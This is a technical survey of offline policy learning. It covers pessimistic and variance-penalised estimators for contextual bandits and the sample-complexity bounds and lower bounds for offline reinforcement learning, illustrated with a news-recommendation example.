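Pessimism lost less in the top two cases and about the same in the third. When the second-best action had the most data, neither rule chose the best action, but pessimism chose the second-best. The top two cases suit pessimism very well, though, since even a rule that ignored the rewards and picked the most frequently logged action would lose nothing in one and 0.01 (before scaling) in the other.

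A harder set of simulations had ten actions, two context features and decision trees of depth five, with 200 runs per configuration. When μ favoured the best actions, pessimism did better throughout. When μ alternated between favouring good and bad actions, a small penalty helped but a large one could do harm. When μ neglected the good actions, both rules did poorly.

They then collected the data with an adaptive algorithm, Thompson sampling. Its action probabilities had either no lower limit or one that fell as T^(−0.2), T^(−0.5) or T^(−0.8). Pessimism helped most when the limit fell as T^(−0.5). At that rate, empirical risk minimisation sometimes got worse as the log grew, even though the sampler's reward model was correct.

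The 33 real datasets came from OpenML, a public repository of classification problems. Jin and colleagues used the real features and labels but simulated the decisions and rewards. They treated each class as an action and gave the correct one a reward of 1 and the others 0, plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. They again generated the logs with Thompson sampling, and they used five-fold cross-validation to choose β from eight values between 0.1 and 15. They report better policies on "many" of the datasets, with the clearest margins at T^(−0.5) and T^(−0.8) and little difference at T^(−0.2), but they give no count or average gain.

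### Variance penalties and clipping

Swaminathan and Joachims had already proposed a penalty of this kind in 2015 under the name *counterfactual risk minimisation*. They first *clip* the propensity weights, replacing any weight above a limit M by M. With non-negative rewards, this can only lower an estimate. They then maximise

v̂_M(π) − λ·√(V̂(π)/n),

where v̂_M is the clipped estimate and V̂(π) is the sample variance of the clipped, weighted rewards. The justification is an empirical version of Bernstein's inequality that holds for all policies in the class at once.

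They tested the method on datasets where each item can have several labels. The logging policy was a classifier trained on 5 per cent of the data, and the log recorded how many labels were wrong but not which ones. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per item over ten runs with full-batch optimisation.

| Dataset | Logging policy | Clipping only | Clipping and variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
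| Scene | 1.543 | 1.193 | 1.168 |
| Yeast | 5.547 | 4.635 | 4.480 |
| TMC | 3.445 | 2.808 | 2.197 |
| LYRL | 1.463 | 0.921 | 0.918 |

The penalty helped significantly on all four datasets, but the gain was large only on TMC. Most of the improvement over the logging policy came from clipping and reweighting.

Jin and colleagues object that the bias from clipping can undermine a guarantee that depends only on the best policy's coverage. The penalised objective has a related problem without clipping. Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins (2023) point out in *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism* that its error bound still contains a term with the largest propensity weight of any policy in the class, although that term shrinks as 1/n.

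### Pessimism without an explicit penalty

Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, showed that a suitable estimator makes a separate penalty unnecessary. *Implicit exploration* adds a constant γ to every logging probability:

ṽ(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / (μ(aᵢ|xᵢ) + γ)] · rᵢ

With non-negative rewards, a rare click can push a plain estimate far too high, but nothing can push it far below zero. Gabbianelli and colleagues therefore bound errors in the two directions separately. For a class of K policies, with probability at least 1 − δ, no estimate exceeds its true value by more than log(K/δ)/(2γn). That limit is the same for every policy, so subtracting it would not change the ranking, and the site can simply maximise ṽ. The loss is at most

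log(2K/δ)/(γn) + 2γ·C(π*),

where C(π*) is the average over readers of Σₐ π*(a|x)·r(x, a)/(μ(a|x) + γ). With γ = 0.02, the bound for policies A and B is 0.04.

If μ never showed a group of readers the best policy's article, that group adds to the loss bound at most twice its contribution to the best policy's value. A group that makes up 1 per cent of readers therefore adds at most 0.02. By contrast, Jin and colleagues' method sets a policy's estimate to −∞ if the policy would give even one recorded reader an article that μ never showed. But if γ is of order 1/√n, the implicit exploration bound can grow as 1/g*, compared with 1/√g* for theirs. Improving this by tuning γ requires knowing how well the log covers the best policy.

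*Logarithmic smoothing* shrinks large terms more gently. Let Zᵢ be the reward on visit i multiplied by its propensity weight. The estimate is

v̂_λ(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/λ)·log(1 + λZᵢ).

A short calculation shows why it rarely comes out much too high. The product of the n factors 1 + λZᵢ has mean (1 + λv(π))ⁿ, which is at most e^(λn·v(π)). By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds its mean by a factor of more than 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by λn gives

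v̂_λ(π) ≤ v(π) + log(1/δ)/(λn) with probability at least 1 − δ.

Implicit exploration with γ = λ/2 has the same limit on overestimation as logarithmic smoothing, but its estimate is never higher. Logarithmic smoothing therefore gives the same protection while underestimating the true value less. The table shows how each method treats policies A and B when the log contains one click on the science story.

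| Estimator | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reweighting | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Clipping, M = 100 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| Implicit exploration, γ = 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.005 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.015 |

All three methods rely on non-negative rewards. If the site scored a click as 0 and no click as −1, clipping and implicit exploration would make poorly covered policies look better. The smoothing formula with λ = 0.04 would be undefined for any visit with no click and a weight of 25 or more.

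*Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* compares the resulting performance guarantees on the chess dataset kropt. With 256 logged decisions, the guaranteed value fell short of the true value by 36 per cent for logarithmic smoothing, 37 per cent for implicit exploration and 92 per cent for clipping with an empirical Bernstein bound. With 16,384 decisions, the shortfalls were 3.5, 4.1 and 13.8 per cent. The paper also tests selection among four policies in 110 scenarios. Plain and self-normalised reweighting sometimes chose a policy worse than the logging policy, but the pessimistic rules never did. Logarithmic smoothing found the best policy about as often as self-normalised reweighting.

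*Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) points out that the variance term in the original learning guarantee does not vanish even when the logging policy is already optimal. For sites that retrain as new batches of data arrive, the paper changes the objective and the estimator and obtains faster convergence.

### Pessimism over several decisions

Jin and colleagues trace the pessimism principle to work on Markov decision processes by Buckman and co-authors in 2020 and by Jin, Yang and Wang in 2021. With finitely many states, the usual method subtracts a penalty bₜ(s, a) from the estimated value of every action at each step of the backward pass through the empirical model. The penalty shrinks as the number of visits to that state and action grows.

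Suppose eight engaged readers saw the match report at the second step and six clicked, while another saw a science story and clicked. The estimated click rates are 0.75 and 1. Subtracting an illustrative penalty of 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of visits gives scores of 0.57 and 0.50. The planner chooses the match report and carries 0.57 back to the first step, so a lucky click at the end of a session cannot inflate the value of an earlier choice.

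If each penalty covers the error in the reward and in the expected value of the next state, the loss is at most

2 · Σₜ Σₛ Σₐ dₜ^π*(s, a) · bₜ(s, a).

The bound is twice the average total penalty per episode under the best policy, π*, so poor coverage of a state that π* never reaches does not increase it. The penalties require either repeated visits to the same states or a model that links different states, whereas Jin and colleagues' one-step penalty requires only the logging probabilities.

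### Criteria other than the average reward

A doctor may prefer a treatment that is slightly worse on average but has fewer disastrous outcomes. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) extends pessimism to criteria that reflect such preferences by estimating the whole distribution of rewards under each policy. For every threshold t, the method reweights the logged data to estimate F(t), the probability that the reward is at most t. The criteria are *Lipschitz*, meaning that if the largest error in F is e, the criterion changes by at most L·e for some constant L. Bounding the error in F for all thresholds and policies therefore gives a valid penalty.

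In contexts where μ never takes the action a policy would take, they set the context's contribution to F(t) to 1, as if the reward were the lowest possible. Unlike a value of −∞, this keeps the bounds finite even if every policy in the class takes some unlogged action. If the log covers the best policy, the loss shrinks as 1/√n, a rate they prove optimal.

Wan and colleagues conclude that general risk criteria are statistically no harder to handle than the average. The bound does depend on the sample size, the policy class and coverage in the same way for both, but it also grows with L, which can be large. For rewards between 0 and 1, L is 1 for the average and 20 for conditional value-at-risk at the 95 per cent level, which averages the outcomes in a 5 per cent tail.

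### Objections to pessimism as a default

Pessimism helped in the opening example because the rarely shown article was bad. The next table shows the average loss when that article's click rate is 0.9 instead. The table also includes optimism, which picks the policy with the highest *upper* confidence bound.

| Science story's click rate | Empirical risk minimisation | Pessimism | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
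| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0 |

Xiao and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem for problems without contexts. They fix the number of times each action appears in the log and score an action by its average reward plus α divided by the square root of that number. Negative values of α give pessimism, zero gives the greedy choice and positive values give optimism. Within a suitable range of α, all three have a worst-case expected loss of order 1/√n_min, up to a logarithmic factor, where n_min is the count for the rarest action. No rule can have a better worst-case rate. They also proved that no rule is close to the best achievable on every problem. A rule that does well on one problem can lose arbitrarily many times more on another than the best worst-case-optimal rule for that problem.

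This is consistent with Jin and colleagues' optimality result, because the two papers consider different sets of problems. Xiao and colleagues take the worst case over a set that includes problems where the best action is the rarest. Jin and colleagues require μ to cover the best policy with probability at least g*, and under that condition empirical risk minimisation can fail. If μ shows the bad science story with probability 1/n, each log contains about one such visit, whatever its length. The average loss of empirical risk minimisation then stays near 0.05, while the bound for pessimism shrinks as 1/√n. The choice between the rules therefore depends on whether the people or algorithms that chose the logged actions already favoured good ones.

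Xiao and colleagues give two arguments for pessimism. One is that it does well if the log covers any one good action, whereas optimism needs good coverage of all the worse ones. Suppose five of ten actions, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the others have one observation each. Pessimism then has a lower loss bound than optimism with probability at least 99.6 per cent. With two actions, that probability is only 50 per cent. These figures compare upper bounds rather than actual losses, but in the simulations pessimism was also the best of the three rules on a growing share of problems as the number of actions rose.

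Their other argument measures the loss relative to the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. By this measure pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the greedy and optimistic rules are not. But a rule can score well on this measure despite large losses when the data cover the best action poorly, which is where pessimism does badly. A site whose operators suspect that its log contains little data on good articles has little reason to adopt this measure.

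A penalty can also be too strong. Swaminathan and Joachims warn that with a very large λ, a policy that avoids every logged action gets the best possible score. Gabbianelli and colleagues add that a large penalty may favour policies that have never earned any recorded reward over policies with good but uncertain estimates.

The penalty also makes optimisation harder. It contains the square root of a variance, which is not a sum over visits, so standard solvers for policy search cannot handle it directly. It adds to the non-concavity that a softmax policy already creates. Jin and colleagues repeatedly replace the penalty with a simpler approximation and search over trees, without a guarantee of finding the global maximum. In Swaminathan and Joachims's full-batch runs on TMC, the penalty raised the average computing time from 136 to 950 seconds.

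Implicit exploration avoids this particular difficulty because its estimate is linear in the policy's action probabilities, like plain reweighting. It can use the same solvers. Wang and colleagues keep an explicit penalty but make it linear too:

β · (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ)/μ(a|xᵢ)

One call to a standard classification solver is then enough. However, this penalty is sensitive to tiny logging probabilities. On a letter-recognition dataset where some were as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, Gabbianelli and colleagues found that it needed very careful tuning, while implicit exploration and clipping worked across most settings.

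Wang and colleagues tested their penalty on four datasets under 24 conditions each. It gave a median improvement of 11.7 per cent over the same methods without pessimism, and beat them in 99.5 per cent of comparisons. The variance penalty improved results by 19.1 per cent where it was applicable, but ran about ten times slower. Wang and colleagues recommend always using some form of pessimism. Their conditions included a deliberately bad logging policy, which should favour the critics of pessimism, but that policy chose an action uniformly at random a tenth of the time. The good actions therefore always appeared in the log, so the experiments do not test the case in which Xiao and colleagues expect pessimism to fail.

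## Uniform bounds with large state spaces and long horizons

The bounds for finitely many states are useless when the state is an image or text. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. If the logging policy μ could reach them all at some step, d_m would be at most about 10⁻²³⁶, and no log would be long enough for the bounds to be useful. In practice, almost every image in the log appears only once, with one action, so the plug-in model has no data on the other actions for that image.

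### Weighting whole sessions

Trajectory weighting, the extension of inverse propensity weighting to whole episodes, avoids this problem because it needs no model of the states. In *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) consider a logging policy that picks each of A actions with equal probability at all H steps. An episode whose actions all match those of a deterministic policy then gets weight A^H. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the variance of one episode's contribution can also be as large as A^H.

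With four articles and ten steps, the weight is 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. By Bernstein's inequality, an error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 820 million sessions for one policy and 2.4 billion for a class of 1,000 policies. The larger class needs only about three times as many sessions, so a simple policy class does not by itself make the required number small.

A better estimator cannot always reduce the number of sessions needed. Suppose the state is the reader's whole history. In one world, readers subscribe at the end of a session if every article matched π's choice, and in another, nobody ever subscribes. The value of π is 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, but the logs from the two worlds can differ only if at least one session agrees with π throughout. A log of 100,000 sessions contains such a session with probability 9 per cent. Every method therefore needs on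 the order of A^H sessions, even when π is the only candidate.

The weights are much smaller for policies that resemble μ. If μ picked π's article 90 per cent of the time at each step, a session that matches π's choices would have a weight of only 2.9. But a uniform bound must also cover policies whose articles μ rarely picks.

### What a policy class can reach

Jia and colleagues looked for a property of the policy class Π that makes learning feasible without assumptions about the process. In this *agnostic* setting, the learner has no model of values or transitions and tries to match the best policy in Π, which may not be optimal. The learner collects its own data, which makes the problem easier than offline evaluation.

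Their measure, the *spanning capacity* C_span, is the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies in Π can together reach at any one step of any deterministic process. It is at most A in a one-step problem and never exceeds SA, A^H or the number of policies in Π.

For example, suppose each policy shows the match report in every state except one, where it shows the election story. There may be billions of such policies, one for every possible image. But without randomness, a session follows the default path and leaves it at most once. After ten steps, these policies together can reach only 11 state-action pairs, so C_span is 11. For the class of all policies, C_span would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

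A site can use this when it collects its log. Before each session, it picks at random one of 11 policies, which show the match report either at every step or at every step but one. Any sequence of articles that a policy in the class could produce then has probability 1/11, so the weights are 11 instead of 1,024. By the same calculation as before, evaluating 1,000 of these policies to within 0.1 takes about 25,000 sessions, compared with 2.3 million under uniform logging.

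If the learner has a simulator that can start from any state, the spanning capacity C_span nearly determines how much data it needs. Jia and colleagues proved an upper bound of order H·C_span·log(|Π|/δ)/ε² and a lower bound of order C_span·log(1/δ)/ε². Without such a simulator, a small spanning capacity is not enough to keep the amount of data small. For each ℓ from 2 to H, and for suitable ε, they constructed a class with C_span of order at most H^(4ℓ+2) that takes on the order of 1/ε^ℓ sessions to learn, up to a limit of 2^(H/3).

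In that construction, each session takes place in one of 2^(2H) combination locks. In some of them, taking the right action at every step raises the chance of a final reward from 1/2 to 3/4. The learner almost never sees the same lock twice, whereas with a simulator it could return to one. The lower bound also applies to logs of complete sessions, because the learner could have collected its data with the logging policy.

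Learning from complete sessions becomes feasible again if the class is also a *sunflower*, meaning that each policy has a few special states and behaves like one of a small set of core policies in any session that avoids them. In the example, the 11 simple policies form the core and each policy has one special state. The learner reweights the core policies' data to account for sessions that avoid the special states. It then identifies which special states a policy is likely to reach and estimates their contribution separately.

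### Reusing a simulator's randomness

In supervised learning, one labelled example can be used to test every prediction rule. *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng) uses a simulator to create data with the same property. A *trajectory tree* is built by simulating every action once from the initial state, then once from each resulting state, down to depth H. A deterministic policy follows one path through the tree, and the total reward along that path is an unbiased estimate of the policy's value. Averaging these estimates over m independent trees gives v̂(π) for every policy.

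By Hoeffding's inequality, 530 trees are enough for a uniform error of 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence when there are 1,000 policies and total rewards lie between 0 and 1. With two actions and ten steps, each tree takes 2,046 simulator calls, or about 1.1 million for all 530. For the class of one-state deviations, the simulator can skip branches that no policy reaches, so each tree takes at most 65 calls and the total falls to about 34,000. Jia and colleagues' upper bound comes from pruning trees in this way.

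The method also works for infinite policy classes. If Π has VC dimension d, its policies produce at most about (e·m·2^H/d)^d different patterns of returns on m trees. The logarithm of this number grows only linearly with H, so the method needs only a moderate number of trees, although the size of each tree grows exponentially with H. The bound does not depend on the number of states. By the usual argument, the policy with the highest average return over the trees is then within 2ε of the best in Π.

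In *PEGASUS*, Ng and Jordan (2013) avoided the exponential growth by assuming access to the simulator's random numbers. Their simulator computes the next state as g(s, a, p), where p is a random number between 0 and 1. In the two-step news example, a new reader becomes engaged after the election story if p is at most 0.9, and after the match report if p is at most 0.5. If p is 0.7, the reader becomes engaged after the election story but restless after the match report.

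A *scenario* consists of a starting state and one random number for each step. The method draws m scenarios in advance and runs every policy on the same ones. For 1,000 policies, 530 scenarios of ten numbers each give the same guarantee as 530 full trees. Evaluating each policy takes 5,300 simulator steps, so the total number of steps depends on how many policies the search examines. With two actions, the number of scenarios needed is polynomial in the VC dimension and the effective horizon and does not depend on the number of states.

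Uniform convergence can still fail with infinitely many actions, even for policies that always take the same action. Ng and Jordan's counterexample has a single random transition, which gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability whatever the action, so every policy has value 0. But the simulator assigns each action a different set of random numbers that produce a reward of −1. For any finite list of scenarios, some action's set contains none of the numbers drawn, so that action has an estimated value of 1. A simpler simulator of the same process would avoid this. For infinite action sets, their guarantee therefore limits the complexity of the simulator and the policies together, and requires smooth transitions and rewards.

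Ng and Jordan found that 30 scenarios were enough to learn to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometre away. The ten policies they trained had median distances of 0.995 to 1.07 kilometres, while earlier work had reported routes of about 7 kilometres. They chose the 15 input features by hand and added rewards for progress towards the goal.

Logged data allow neither method. A log contains only one branch of each tree, and the other branches can't be observed afterwards. It also doesn't record p. If a reader became restless after the match report, p was above 0.5, but the election story would have kept that reader engaged only if p was below 0.9, which the log doesn't show. Even inferring that p was above 0.5 requires knowing g.

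Kearns and colleagues also treat the case where the only data are sessions that all start from the same state and choose actions uniformly at random. The amount of data needed is again linear in the VC dimension but exponential in the horizon, as with trajectory weighting.

### Fitting value functions

Another approach is to assume that a class of functions can describe values across states. For each step t, a candidate function fₜ(s, a) predicts the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Each candidate f defines a *greedy* policy π_f, which takes the action with the highest prediction. The true optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation: the value at one step equals the immediate reward plus the expected highest value at the next. The *Bellman error* measures how far a candidate is from satisfying it:

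E(f) = (1/H) Σₜ average over the log's distribution of [fₜ(s, a) − rₜ(s, a) − Σ Pₜ(s′|s, a) · max over a′ of fₜ₊₁(s′, a′)]²

Duan, Jin and Li (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, applied empirical risk minimisation to this quantity. The risk here is the Bellman error and not negative policy value, so a further step is needed to bound the policy's loss:

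v* − v(π_f) ≤ 2H·√(C·E(f)),

where v* is the value of the best policy of all. The *concentrability* coefficient C is the largest ratio between the probability that some policy reaches a state-action pair and the pair's frequency in the log's distribution. Concentrability can be modest even when d_m is tiny, because an image that is rare in the log may be rare under every policy.

A tight bound on the loss requires a very small Bellman error. With ten steps and C = 20, a Bellman error of 0.0001 guarantees only that the loss is below 0.89 clicks per session. Lowering that bound to 0.1 requires a Bellman error of 0.00000125. If the best function in the class has a Bellman error of 0.0001, more data cannot lower the bound below 0.89.

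A function with a smaller Bellman error can give a worse policy. In a one-step problem, suppose two articles have click rates of 0.80 and 0.70 and appear equally often in the log. A function that predicts 0.50 and 0.40 has a Bellman error of 0.09 but ranks the articles correctly. One that predicts 0.74 and 0.76 has an error of 0.0036 but ranks the worse article first. Minimising Bellman error selects the second function and loses 0.10, which is within the inequality's bound of 0.17.

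Estimating the Bellman error from a log is also difficult. The obvious method replaces the expected next value with the value of the one recorded next state, which adds the variance of that value to the estimate. Suppose an article has no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or 0. The correct prediction is 0.5, but its squared residual is 0.25 on every visit.

If the data contain two independent next states for each state-action pair, subtracting half the squared difference between their values removes this bias. Duan and colleagues proved that the function with the lowest corrected estimate then has a Bellman error close to the lowest in the class. The excess is bounded by Rademacher complexities and a term of order H²/√n. The result requires no assumption about the function class or the logged data. But when states are images, only a simulator or a process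 that can be rewound can supply the second next state.

They proved that, with a single next state, every method can have an excess Bellman error of order √S/n (up to a constant limit), even with two candidate functions and one action. The bound therefore depends on the number of states again. If S states are equally common, a log much shorter than √S rarely contains the same state twice, so it gives little direct evidence of how much of the variation in outcomes is random.

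*Completeness* removes this obstacle. A class is complete if applying the Bellman equation to any candidate function for step t + 1 gives a function for step t that is also in the class. *Fitted Q-iteration* then works backwards by least squares, fitting the reward at the last step and, at each earlier step, the reward plus the highest value predicted for the next step. The next step's function is already fixed, so the noise it adds is the same for every candidate and does not bias the choice between them.

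For typical parametric classes, the basic bound on the Bellman error shrinks as 1/√n, so after the conversion the bound on the policy's loss shrinks only as n^(−1/4). A sharper analysis by Duan and colleagues improves the Bellman error bound to order 1/n, so the bound on the loss shrinks as 1/√n.

With finitely many states, the class of all tables is always complete. Adding a single function to a restricted class can break completeness, because each earlier step then needs new functions too. Duan and colleagues also analyse a method that keeps the original class unchanged and uses a second class to approximate the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The bound for this method includes the complexity of both classes.

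### Why correct value functions are not enough

*Realisability* is a weaker condition than completeness, requiring only that the class contain the true value function. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) showed in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that even a strong form of realisability is not enough for sample-efficient evaluation. When the values of every policy are linear in d known features and the log covers all directions in feature space equally, evaluating any policy to within a constant error can still take on the order of (d/2)^H samples.

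The construction makes small errors grow at every step. With eight features, each step has four ordinary states and one special state that never appears in the log. An action in an ordinary state can lead to the special state at the next step. The special state's features are half the sum of the four ordinary states' features for that action, so its value is twice their common value. Any error therefore doubles with each step backwards.

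With ten steps, the policy's value is 0 if the mean reward in the last ordinary states is 0, and 1 if that mean is 1/1,024. The recorded rewards are all 1 or −1, so distinguishing the two cases takes on the order of 1,024² samples, or about a million, although the process has only 50 states. The log covers every feature but does not include the special states, so concentrability fails.

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that concentrability does not close the gap. Their function class contains only two functions, which can describe the values of every policy, and the logged data cover all reachable state-action pairs with a concentrability coefficient C ≤ 16. Even so, a method needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) samples to find a nearly optimal policy, where S is the number of states. For 10²³⁶ states, that is more than 10⁷⁸ samples,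 up to a constant factor. The result holds with a horizon of only three steps.

The difficulty comes from *over-coverage*. The log includes states no policy can reach, and their outcomes obscure what happens in the reachable ones. Pessimism cannot solve this, because the lower bound applies to every method. A second construction has no unreachable states, because its log comes from a mixture of policies, each observed at a particular step. But the log still gives too much weight to states that are rare at other steps.

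| | Wang and colleagues | Foster and colleagues, any log | Foster and colleagues, log from policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of all policies | Linear in d features | In a class of two functions | In a class of two functions |
| Coverage | All feature directions | All reachable pairs, C ≤ 16 | All reachable pairs, with coefficient C |
| Samples needed, order | (d/2)^H | S^(1/3) | Smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)) |

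These results do not rule out better guarantees under stronger assumptions. Wang and colleagues show that linear values are enough if the distribution of the logged data is close to that of the policy being evaluated. According to Duan and colleagues, Xie and Jiang's 2020 method assumes only realisability of the optimal values about the function class, but it requires stronger coverage and converges more slowly.

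### Processes with more structure

Many images can show the same underlying situation. In a *block MDP*, a small number of hidden states determine the rewards and transitions, and each image can come from only one hidden state. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) studied what a learner needs to exploit this structure when it has a policy class but no class of value functions.

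They introduced the *policy emulator*, a small model with finitely many states that satisfies |v̂(π) − v(π)| ≤ ε for every policy in Π. Its transition probabilities need not match those between images, as long as this bound holds. Their algorithm builds the emulator from a number of samples polynomial in the number of hidden states, the number of actions, the horizon, 1/ε, log|Π| and a coverage coefficient.

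The algorithm needs to restart from images it has already seen and from a distribution that covers the process well. Restarting lets it try the same actions repeatedly from the same image. Two images of the same hidden state give the same average reward under any fixed sequence of actions, so the algorithm can work backwards from the last step to find which images belong together. A log in which every image appears only once does not allow this comparison.

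Neither good coverage nor a simulator is enough by itself for sample-efficient learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues constructed block MDPs where the learner needs exponentially many samples in H, even with a restart distribution whose concentrability coefficient is only 6. In another construction, the learner can query a simulator at any state-action pair, and some distribution covers all policies with a coefficient of 2. Learning still takes exponentially many samples because the learner cannot find that distribution. These lower bounds apply to deterministic algorithms that return a policy from Π. They also cite a 2024 result that concentrability does not make agnostic learning from a fixed log feasible.

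Logs are more useful when the complexity comes from events that actions cannot influence, such as which piece comes next in Tetris. *Minimax PAC Bounds for Learning in Exogenous Contextual MDPs* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where these events, called contexts, are independent and seen before acting. If the rewards and the effects of each action are known, evaluating a policy or finding a good one takes about 1/((1−γ)³ε²) sampled contexts, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of possible contexts. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, on a scale where values can reach 10, this expression is about 1,000.

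If the transitions are unknown, their policy evaluation method needs additional samples, and the number needed grows with the number of controlled states. It also needs about 1/((1−γ)²ε²) fresh transitions for each state and context in question, which a fixed log cannot supply. These guarantees hold for one query at a time, not for all policies at once.

*Adaptive Estimation and Optimal Control in Offline Contextual MDPs without Stationarity* (Bhattacharyya, Chakrabarty and Banerjee, 2026) estimates the transition density from a fixed log without assuming that the process is stationary. It states that any method of minimising the resulting estimated cost inherits its convergence rates. But that cost covers a single transition, so the guarantee does not address how errors build up over H steps. The density estimate can also converge slowly. When the paper's smoothness index is 1, halving the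 bound on the estimate's squared error takes about 32 times as much data, ignoring logarithmic factors.

When the transitions are known and the contexts are independent of the actions, a log can provide the scenarios for Ng and Jordan's method. For example, recorded sequences of Tetris pieces can be used to evaluate any policy, because the pieces do not depend on how the logged player moved. If total rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then 530 recorded sequences of ten pieces would be enough to evaluate 1,000 fixed policies over ten moves, all to within 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence.
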